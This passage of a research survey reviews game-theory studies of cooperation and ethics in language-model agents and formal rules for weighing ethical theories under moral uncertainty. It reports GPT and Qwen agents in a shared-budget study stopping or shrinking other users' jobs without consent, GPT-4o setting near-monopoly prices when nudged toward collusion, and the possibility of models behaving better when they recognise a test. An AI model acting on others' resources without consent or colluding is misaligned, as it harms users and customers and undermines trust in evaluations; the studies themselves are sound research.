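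Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for this repeated game. They then simulated populations of 12 players, repeatedly replacing a random player with a copy of another, usually a successful one, until only one attitude remained. With four players of each attitude at the start, aggressive players would take over a third of the time if attitude made no difference. With strategies by ChatGPT-4o, they took over between 13% and 19% of the time, depending on the prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by accident, the range rose to between 16% and 28%. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidents help aggressive players because opponents cannot be sure that a defection was deliberate.

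*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) returns to a single round but lets people differ in what they want. Some are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but do not want to be exploited. People can see which AI the other person uses, but not which type of person they have met. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one lets its owner choose.

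Ao and Wu illustrate their model with the payoffs used above, plus an extra benefit of 3 for conditional cooperators when both sides cooperate. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. Moral AI lowers this threshold to one sixth, because a conditional cooperator who sees that the other side must cooperate can safely do the same.

In the model, 60% of conditional cooperators adopt moral AI when they make up a third of the population. Leaving aside the extra benefit, conditional cooperators then earn 1.16 on average, more than the 1 that everyone would earn without AI. But selfish people earn 1.8, because they exploit the owners of moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that the kind of person who earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls toward one sixth, half its starting level, where demand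 for moral AI disappears and everyone defects.

The easier moral AI is to recognise, the further this decline goes. If people can identify the other side's AI only half the time, the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at one third. Letting people refuse partners could prevent the decline. In one equilibrium everyone, including the selfish, adopts moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not, so everyone earns 3. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model does not determine which one a real population would reach.

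AI agents that always cooperate can also influence people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small fraction of such agents stabilises cooperation, though the effect depends on how strongly people imitate success. In another model, people become less cooperative when they perceive the agents as cooperative enough. In experiments, participants have cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people, which supports the worry that people will exploit cooperative AI.

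An ethical rule that makes an agent refuse unfair treatment may work better than one that makes it generous. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) simulates the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a receiver. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The model has 100 human proposers, who offer either half of the sum or a tenth of it, and 100 human receivers. Some AI agents always offer half, and others reject anything less.

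When people imitate success only weakly, a single strict AI receiver is enough to make fair offers and strict receivers the norm among humans. When people almost always copy whoever earns more, it takes about 58 strict AI receivers, and generous proposers have no effect on their own. Strict receivers make low offers worthless to the people who make them, whereas generous proposers pay strict and lenient receivers alike, which gives people no reason to become strict.

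### One shared agent or one for each person

All of these models compare populations that follow different rules. The result for a group can also change when the AI model stays the same and only the number of people each agent serves differs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with up to five language models in 77 scenarios where several users compete for a limited resource. Either one agent serves all the users, or each user has their own agent and the agents can message each other.

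The scenarios cover four settings. Researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight, programmers try to merge code before a deadline, urgent patients seek appointments at a full clinic, and groups order food or book trips together. In the first two settings, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the highest achievable value. At the clinic, success means that the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the patient who made room gets a new one. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models.

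| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, a shared agent honoured one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as separate agents did. At the clinic, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra did almost equally well as a shared agent and as separate agents when patients gave all the urgent information in one call.

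Selfishness explains little of this. In the job-budget setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often committed to the order before the message arrived.

Consideration for others did not guarantee a good group result either. In the job-budget setting, OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen model stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A Claude model judged whether the other users had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

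Separate agents could match or beat a shared one when they had suitable instructions. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success with separate Opus 5 agents rose from 71% to 95%. In the job-budget setting, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent once they had a lead agent that ranked jobs by value. These remedies require someone who can instruct all the agents or appoint a lead, and there may be no such person when strangers' agents meet. Certifying a single agent would therefore provide little evidence of how a group of them will behave.

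## Tests that make AI systems play games

In population models, each AI system follows a known rule, such as utilitarianism or tit-for-tat. A trained language model may contain no rule that anyone can read, so researchers have it play games and infer its tendencies from its moves.

Researchers choose a game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and write a story around it in which, for instance, cooperating means keeping a contract and defecting means breaking it. The model reads the story and plays one round, or sometimes many, against a fixed strategy or another model. The researchers then compare its moves with the payoffs or with a moral standard.

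The researchers also choose the moral standard, and other people may reject it. Suppose they count every cooperation as moral and every defection as immoral. A model plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates and ten against one who always defects. It cooperates ten times with the first but only once with the second, so it scores 55%. Someone who thinks a cheated partner may cheat back would give it 100%. A single score doesn't show this disagreement, but separate scores for each opponent, or scores for the same moves under several ethical theories, would.

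### Two games and three moral stories

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models in MoralSim, a simulation where cooperating always counts as the moral choice. Its two games are the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, two players each decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows, and the players split it equally. If each has $10 and the pot grows by half, both end with $15 if they put in everything and $10 if they put in nothing. But each dollar a player puts in returns only 75 cents to that player, so a selfish player puts in nothing.

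Each game comes with three moral stories. In one, two business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully. In another, two rival companies can train their language models on data that violates users' privacy. In the third, two makers of a household cleaner can use a cheaper formula that harms the environment. A neutral version leaves out the moral context.

In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies compete for new users, of whom there are normally 100 a month. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, the violator gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and the total falls to 60, so each gets 30.

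The models receive no explicit goal and face an opponent that either always cooperates or always defects. In some runs, the simulation ends early if a model's payoff falls below a threshold, which puts its "survival" at risk. The morality score is the share of rounds in which a model cooperates or, in the public goods game, the average share of its money it puts into the pot. The survival rate is the share of risky rounds in which the model stays above the threshold.

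| Model | Morality score, neutral version | Morality score, moral stories | Survival rate, moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 99% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% | 100% |

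The moral stories raised every model's score, but none came close to cooperating all the time. All of them cooperated less when their survival was at risk, and less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game.

Backmann and colleagues also report how much each model earned, as a share of the range available to it in each round given the opponent's move. This adds almost no information, because a selfish move always earns the most in the current round of both games, which makes the measure essentially 100% minus the morality score. It also doesn't capture later rewards, such as the higher earnings of two tit-for-tat players compared with two defectors.

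Models with similar scores can behave differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% and Llama 3.3 scored 49%. Claude tended to reciprocate, following its opponents' previous moves more closely than any other model did, and the opponent's strategy was the best predictor of its scores. Llama was much harder to predict. The game, story, opponent and survival risk together explained only 26% of the variation in its scores, compared with 72% for Claude.

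Most models scored highest in the contract story and lowest in the privacy story, although privacy violations hurt people outside the rivalry. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models may treat a business partner better than a competitor. The payoffs cover only the two companies, so the users whose privacy is at stake appear only in the story.

### What counts as socially beneficial

A moral standard can also come from the payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a utilitarian standard, defining the socially beneficial outcome as the one with the highest total payoff for the two players. The study tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to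 speed up deployment.

The scenarios come from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involve several actors, matched them to six simple games, wrote the scenarios and rejected the weaker ones. Each scenario has payoffs between −10 and 10, but in the main test the models are given only the story. Each game is played once, with the same model on both sides.

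Cobben and colleagues checked their standard against two others. A Rawlsian standard, after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the outcome that is best for the worse-off player. Nash welfare measures how far each player is above their lowest possible payoff and multiplies the two amounts.

These standards can differ in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The total is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do, so either outcome meets the utilitarian standard. The Rawlsian standard requires both to swerve, because the worse-off driver then gets 3 instead of 1. Nash welfare, calculated here by multiplying the drivers' gains over the crash payoff, is also higher when both swerve (13 × 13 = 169) than when only one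 does (15 × 11 = 165).

The three standards picked the same outcomes in 90% of the scenarios and differed only in Chicken. However, all three count only the two players' payoffs. In the weapons scenario, the people whom the drones might kill have no payoffs of their own.

Models missed the socially beneficial outcome in 39% of cases. The table shows how often seven of the models reached that outcome in four of the games. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by taking a risk together, but a player who takes it alone loses out. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

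| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Battle of the Sexes | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 40% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 57% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 50% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 44% | 38% | 28% | 33% |
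| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 47% | 61% |

Newer versions have replaced most of these models. Providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs.

Players can miss an outcome without being selfish. In Battle of the Sexes, two players who cannot communicate and each flip a coin will match half the time, so an average of 47% is close to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same 47% means at least one side defected in more than half of cases. In another game, which only requires both players to pick the same option, models succeeded 85% of the time when they could see the payoffs. They did so partly by picking whichever option came first, and shuffling the options lowered their success by 10.5 percentage points.

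Adding numerical payoffs to the stories for Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma also lowered the share of socially beneficial outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, 91% of the time. Most of these models would therefore have looked far more selfish in a test that used only payoff tables.

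Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the outcomes by describing new institutions in the prompts of six models. Depending on the version, players could exchange messages, sign binding contracts, face penalties for breaking an agreement, pay each other, or receive private recommendations from a trusted mediator. Without any of these, the models reached the socially beneficial outcome 62% of the time. Contracts raised that rate by 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it by 31, to about 93%.

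Some of the remedies increased crashes in Chicken, from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models often went straight when they predicted that the other driver would swerve. The models stayed the same throughout, so a high score in these games may reflect the quality of the mediator more than that of the model.

### Training a selfish agent and a Kantian one

Researchers who train an agent on a particular ethical theory can check its moves against that theory. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to be selfish and another to follow the *homo moralis* formula, with equal weight on self-interest and on the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone did the same. Each version learned from 400 worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. Lu and colleagues then tested both in two games that were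 not in the training data.

In the trust game, the first player can invest or leave both players with 30 points. After an investment, the second player either shares the proceeds equally or keeps most of them. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers either an equal or an unequal split of 100 points, and both players get 10 if the responder refuses. The table includes results from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

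| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Second player shares | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposer offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Responder accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training changed how GPT-4o played, but neither agent reliably followed its theory. A selfish second player should never share, yet the selfish agent shared 55% of the time. When a proposer offered it 15 points and kept 85, it always refused, which left it with 10 points instead of 15.

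The Kantian agent refused the same offer 98% of the time. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian should propose the unequal split and accept any offer. If everyone did this, each player would average 50 points across the two roles, the same as with equal splits, so the moral half of the formula is the same either way and the choice depends on self-interest. The agent's equal offers fit its prediction that responders would often refuse an unequal one, but that prediction doesn't explain its own refusals.

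The agent also departed from the predicted choice in the trust game. In one version, the second player can share the points, which gives each player 50, or keep them, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10. Players average 50 points whether everyone shares or everyone keeps, so the agent should again follow self-interest and keep the points, but it shared them every time.

An agent can cooperate almost constantly without following Kantian morality. Original GPT-4o shared 95% of the time, but its play hardly changed with the payoffs, and Lu and colleagues estimate the Kantian weight that best fits its choices at only 0.05. They estimate the weight at 0.41 for the Kantian agent, whose target was 0.5, and at 0.17 for the selfish agent, whose target was zero.

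Cooperation can also be harmful. Lu and colleagues had the agents set prices in a market with two firms. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, and the Kantian agent charged the least. GPT-4o would score better if only the firms' payoffs counted, even though customers would pay higher prices.

When the prompt stressed competition, the Kantian agent even priced below the competitive equilibrium. This is good for customers but conflicts with the formula, which gives a firm a reason to charge more. The formula has each firm consider what would happen if its rival did the same, and two identical firms that charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price.

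Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi instead train agents with moral rewards in repeated dilemmas. According to Backmann and colleagues' summary of this work, ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

How far this happens depends on the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, an agent whose reward is the sum of both payoffs cooperates even with a constant defector, who then gets 5 in every round while the agent gets nothing. The reward could instead be the agent's own payoff, minus 3 whenever it defects against a cooperator, like the regulator's penalty in the previous section. The agent would then cooperate with cooperators but defect against defectors. The second reward protects the agent better, but it also builds in the view that defectors lose their claim to cooperation.

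### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A game score by itself measures only performance, because an agent can make the right move for a bad reason or for no reason.

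Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing moral competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Moral decisions depend on many features of a situation, while other features are irrelevant. Moral views also differ across cultures, so a system used worldwide may need to meet more than one standard.

UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, gives an example of the second obstacle. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. It makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A good test would vary both details, because a competent model should change its judgment only when the party is involved.

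Details with no moral relevance have strongly affected some models' answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested a small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Changing the labels of the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the model's apparent preferences about whom to spare. With the letters, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Swapping the original labels between the two options also changed the results substantially.

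Later models' verdicts change less after small edits but still depend on how the researcher asks. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models on 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as the models' verdicts changed on a second attempt. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

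The format of the question had the largest effect. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or gave the model the story without instructions. A model reached the same verdict under all three formats in only 36% of cases. In MoralSim, rewording the prompts moved the morality scores of two models by only about 2 percentage points on average. The two results are compatible because rewording doesn't change the format or the point of view.

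A changed answer is not always a mistake, though. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models dilemmas about androids. GPT-4o always sacrificed an android to save a human, but when getting information needed for human safety required killing an android, it killed the android in only 23% of trials. Li and colleagues see such reversals as inconsistent, and their main benchmark gives shooting an android for information the top rating for "harmlessness" because the information helps to protect humans. A deontologist could reply that the second case is more like the surgeon who kills one patient for the organs, because the killing is the means to the good result. Researchers have to decide which differences between cases matter morally before they can call a model inconsistent, and ethical theories disagree about this too.

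*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, finds similar problems across the field. It surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models, and all but one scored the models' verdicts. Fifty-two compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' judgments. Only ten checked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched the reference.

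Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to match. They would rather test whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. They also want users to be able to steer a model toward different reasonable views. *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) reports that models favor certain ethical theories, including a form of utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, so it may be harder to steer them toward some views than others.

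Their other main objection is that nearly all tests point out the morally relevant facts. MoralSim does this when it offers a company the option to "use privacy-violating user data". An agent at a real company might have to notice the privacy problem by itself in a long list of files. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) found that six leading models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral cases, but several did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts when these were mixed in with irrelevant details.

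Asking a model for its reasons is not enough to tell whether it is competent. None of the 69 papers tested whether a model's stated justification was the real basis for its verdict. Cobben and colleagues found that four models wrote more about overall welfare before socially beneficial outcomes, and more about maximising their own payoffs before other outcomes, but this correlation does not show that the written reasons caused the choices.

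May does not think current models have moral competence, while Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes them as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Both could be right, because a model might produce better arguments than most people without basing its actions on them.

### The case for scoring behaviour

The difference between what models argue and what they do is also the best reason to keep testing their behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them. Li and colleagues gave models dilemmas from a video game, both as text summaries and as full scenes in which the model plays a character and has to act. Three quarters of the models made significantly different choices in the two versions.

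Lu and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked their agents about self-driving cars. The selfish and the Kantian agent both approved of cars that save the most lives, so asking only for their approval would not have distinguished them. But the selfish agent became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the Kantian agent's answer stayed the same.

An AI system's actions also affect people more directly than its reasons do. A regulator can use a simulated market to learn whether a pricing agent tends to collude, even if nobody knows whether the agent understands why collusion is wrong.

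Bad results support stronger conclusions than good ones. Grok 4.1 Fast reached mutual cooperation in only 2% of its prisoner's dilemmas, which is reason enough not to let it negotiate arms limits alone. A good result might change in a different format. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, although Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in fewer than 1% of the samples they checked.

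Researchers could learn more from the same games by choosing payoffs for which ethical theories recommend different moves. Lu and colleagues did this for most of their training examples, keeping prisoner's dilemmas in which the best strategy under the target theory differed from what other kinds of player, such as pure altruists, would do.

The same approach would work for testing AI models. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish player always defects. A utilitarian and a *homo moralis* with a moral weight of 0.75 treat a cooperator differently only when a lone defector's payoff is between 6 and 9. Researchers could therefore test a model at payoffs of 5, 8 and 10 to see which of the three theories its behaviour fits, without deciding in advance which theory is correct.

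## Weighting ethical theories by credence

Even if a test shows which ethical theory an AI model's behaviour fits, the model's designers still have to decide which theory it should follow. Designers who are unsure, or who serve people who disagree, may prefer to give several theories some influence.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the standard way of doing this, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). For each action, it multiplies every theory's choiceworthiness value by that theory's credence and adds up the results. The expected choiceworthiness of an action a is

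EC(a) = c₁v₁(a) + c₂v₂(a) + … + cₙvₙ(a),

where cᵢ is the credence of theory i and vᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness that theory i gives the action. MEC recommends the action with the highest total.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to do good with the money. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that assigns a value of 1,000 to giving the money to a malaria charity and 10 to giving it to the winner's family. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a second theory that assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to the family. The expected value is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 for the charity and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 for the family. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) therefore recommends the charity, although the winner thinks the theory that favors the family is more likely to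 be correct.

The main argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is that people already consider both probability and stakes when they are uncertain about other things. Drivers wear seat belts even though a crash is unlikely, because a crash would be so bad. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently.

### Confidence or popularity

In that argument, credence is one agent's confidence that a theory is correct. Szabo and colleagues, who devised the firefighting robot in the first section, instead use the term for the degree to which a society accepts the theory. The formula is the same in both cases, but the reasons for using it differ.

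Credences of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology could describe a society where everyone is 99% confident in utilitarianism, or one where 99% of people are certain of utilitarianism and 1% are certain of deontology. In the first society, everyone has a reason to hedge, as with the seat belt. In the second, nobody is uncertain, so the seat belt argument doesn't apply. MEC is then a way to settle a dispute between people, and its supporters have to show that it is fair.

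MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly or misreport their own rankings. If the weights are shares of a population rather than credences, a deontologist could therefore gain influence by reporting a score of −10,000 instead of −10.

Engineers can easily confuse the probability that a theory is correct with the share of people who support it. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes an early version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) built from three language models, trained on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics data. It presents MEC as a response to uncertainty about which theory is correct, but justifies equal credences with a survey in which roughly a third of philosophers supported each approach.

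### How a 1% theory decides

The robot can go through the right door to save a collapsed person, or through the left door, where there is a 50% chance that four people need help. Szabo and colleagues give the two doors these scores.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| **Right** | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

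The utilitarian scores match the expected number of deaths. In the deontological scores, abandoning the collapsed person is far worse than risking the lives of people who may not be there. Utilitarianism favours left by 1 point, or 0.99 after weighting, while deontology favours right by 9,000 points, or 90 after weighting. Under MEC the robot therefore goes right, as it would for any credence in deontology above 1 in 9,001.

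This is an example of fanaticism, in which a theory with low credence determines a decision because it assigns very large numbers. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is vulnerable to the most extreme form of it. Whatever theories and actions a designer starts with, and however small a credence the designer sets aside, some additional theory with that credence would determine the whole ranking. The proof constructs such a theory by dividing its scores by its credence, which cancels its low weight, and spacing the scores far enough apart that the other theories cannot change their order. A theory with a credence of one in a million could outweigh the utilitarian preference for the left door by scoring the right door a million points higher.

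Makins observes that MEC's vulnerability to fanaticism and its sensitivity to stakes come from the same feature. Someone who is 1% confident that an act is monstrous may be wise to avoid it, for the same reason that drivers wear seat belts. Letting 1% of the public overrule the other 99% is harder to defend. This case worries Szabo and colleagues, who argue that fanaticism defeats the democratic purpose of including several theories.

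The robot's numbers also weaken the duty to rescue. Szabo and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, but −10,000 is finite. If deontology's scores stayed the same, MEC would send the robot left once that saved at least 91 more expected lives than going right. A score of minus infinity would prevent this, but allowing infinite scores would make the expected choiceworthiness of every action undefined. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is because a reasonable agent has some tiny credence in a theory that makes any given action infinitely wrong, and some in another that makes it infinitely right. They note that a small chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same problem in ordinary decision theory, where nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

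### Whether theories share a unit

Both examples assume an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that more is at stake in a choice under one ethical theory than under another. If the theories share no unit, rescaling one of them can change the result. For example, multiplying every score in the lottery winner's family-centred theory by 100 raises the charity's total to 2,800 and the family's to 3,604, so MEC now recommends the family.

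The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range of values, to treat them fairly. If each theory's better door scores 1 and its worse door scores 0, the left door's total is 0.99 and the right door's is 0.01, so the robot now goes left.

Szabo and colleagues object that a designer can't simply scale away real differences in stakes. For example, international law forbids torture whatever the consequences, and some versions of utilitarianism attach enormous value to the distant future.

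*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates an objection to giving every theory the same range of values. Suppose one utilitarian theory counts only humans, while another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans scores 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves the first score at 100 but raises the second to 500. If an empty world scores 0 and both theories are rescaled to the same range, the 100 humans are worth the whole range on the first theory but only a fifth of it on the second. Someone who moved from the first theory to the second would have to give humans less weight, even though both theories originally valued them equally.

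However, the objection works only if the original numbers share a unit. Szabo and colleagues assume they do, and base the robot's scores on numbers philosophers have used in similar examples. MacAskill and colleagues think some theories are comparable but doubt that all are. They compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and this prioritarian theory values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. For a 64-year-old, the gains are 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54. One prioritarian point is therefore worth 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 16.5 in the second. If two theories this similar have no fixed exchange rate, it is hard to see how there could be one between utilitarianism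 and a duty to rescue.

Makins proposes replacing the theories' own scores with the agent's desires. The agent asks how much they would want each action if a given theory were true, which puts all the answers on one scale. This may work for a person, but a robot's designers would have to decide whose desires to use, and people who disagree about morality may also disagree about that.

### Giving each theory an equal say

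MacAskill and colleagues recommend using the original scores when theories are comparable. Otherwise, they recommend variance normalisation, which gives every theory's scores the same spread. This method subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) then uses the new scores.

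Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation differs from equalising ranges when theories distribute their scores differently. Suppose a strict theory forbids five of ten actions, scoring them 0, and permits the other five, scoring them 10. A second theory scores one action 0, eight actions 5 and one action 10. Both have a range of 10, but their standard deviations are 5 and about 2.2. After division, their ranges are 2 and about 4.5, so the strict theory no longer gains influence by placing every action at an extreme.

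A geometric argument supports scaling all theories' scores to the same standard deviation. A theory's scores for n actions define a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all actions equally has no effect on the decision, so one measure of a theory's influence is the distance from its point to the nearest point where all scores are equal. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories with the same standard deviation and equal credence have equal influence by this measure.

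With only two actions, though, variance normalisation always favours the theory with more credence, because each theory has just one gap in value between the actions, and normalisation makes those gaps equal. It sends the robot left, but it would also do so if utilitarianism had a credence of 0.51.

Adding a useless action can also change the result. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, so the robot goes left. Now suppose it can also stay in the hallway, which scores −3 on utilitarianism and −10,000 on deontology. Neither theory ranks staying above either door, but adding it changes the standard deviations. The weighted advantage of left under utilitarianism becomes 0.73, while that of right under deontology becomes 0.85, so the robot now goes right.

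MacAskill and colleagues accept that the available options can affect the ranking in this way, because the alternative is to calculate each theory's spread over all conceivable actions, which nobody can list. Takeshita and colleagues also normalise over the actions under comparison, for a similar reason.

Their system shows another limit of normalisation. The deontological model's score is its estimated probability that an action is permissible, and the virtue model's score is how positive or negative the most likely character trait sounds. Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives them the same spread, but the probability that an action is permissible still doesn't measure how strong a duty is.

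### Following one theory

A designer can avoid intertheoretic comparisons by having the robot follow only the theory with the highest credence, which here means going left. Philosophers call this rule "my favourite theory".

MacAskill and colleagues reject "my favourite theory" partly because it ignores stakes. In one of their cases, Susan can give all of her medicine to a human, give it all to a chimpanzee, or split it between them, and she is evenly divided over whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Under each theory, giving all of it to one patient is permissible, giving all of it to the other is extremely wrong, and splitting it is slightly wrong. If these are scored 0, −100 and −1, splitting has an expected choiceworthiness of −1 and each of the other two options has −50. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) therefore favours the sensible compromise, which "my favourite theory" can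 never choose because neither theory ranks it first.

The rule's verdict also depends on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires killing one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. They then learn that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and give each 0.3. The theory that forbids the killing is now the favourite, although the person is no less confident that the killing is right. Under MEC, the two versions' weighted scores still add up to the same total as before.

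Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, answer that two views are versions of one theory only if the agent is certain they will never recommend different actions. But someone who is 98% confident in prioritarianism may be unsure how much extra weight the worse off should get. If that confidence is split evenly among 98 versions, each gets 1%, and a 2% credence in utilitarianism makes it the favourite.

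### Trimming extreme scores

Szabo and colleagues keep the original numbers but change how the rule averages them. For each action, their k-trimmed highest mean ranks the theories from lowest score to highest, then removes theories from the bottom as long as their combined credence is no more than k. It does the same from the top and adds up the remaining weighted scores. If k is 0.1, the rule removes deontology for both doors and the robot goes left.

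This rule is provably not fanatical for credences up to k, but it is fanatical for any credence above k. For example, if k is 0.1, deontology has no influence on the robot at a credence of 0.10, but at 0.11 it alone determines what the robot does.

The trimmed mean can also violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to respect a unanimous preference. In this example, all three theories favour the left door.

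| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory A (credence 0.1)** | 100 | 50 |
| **Theory B (credence 0.2)** | 52 | 51 |
| **Theory C (credence 0.7)** | 1 | 0 |

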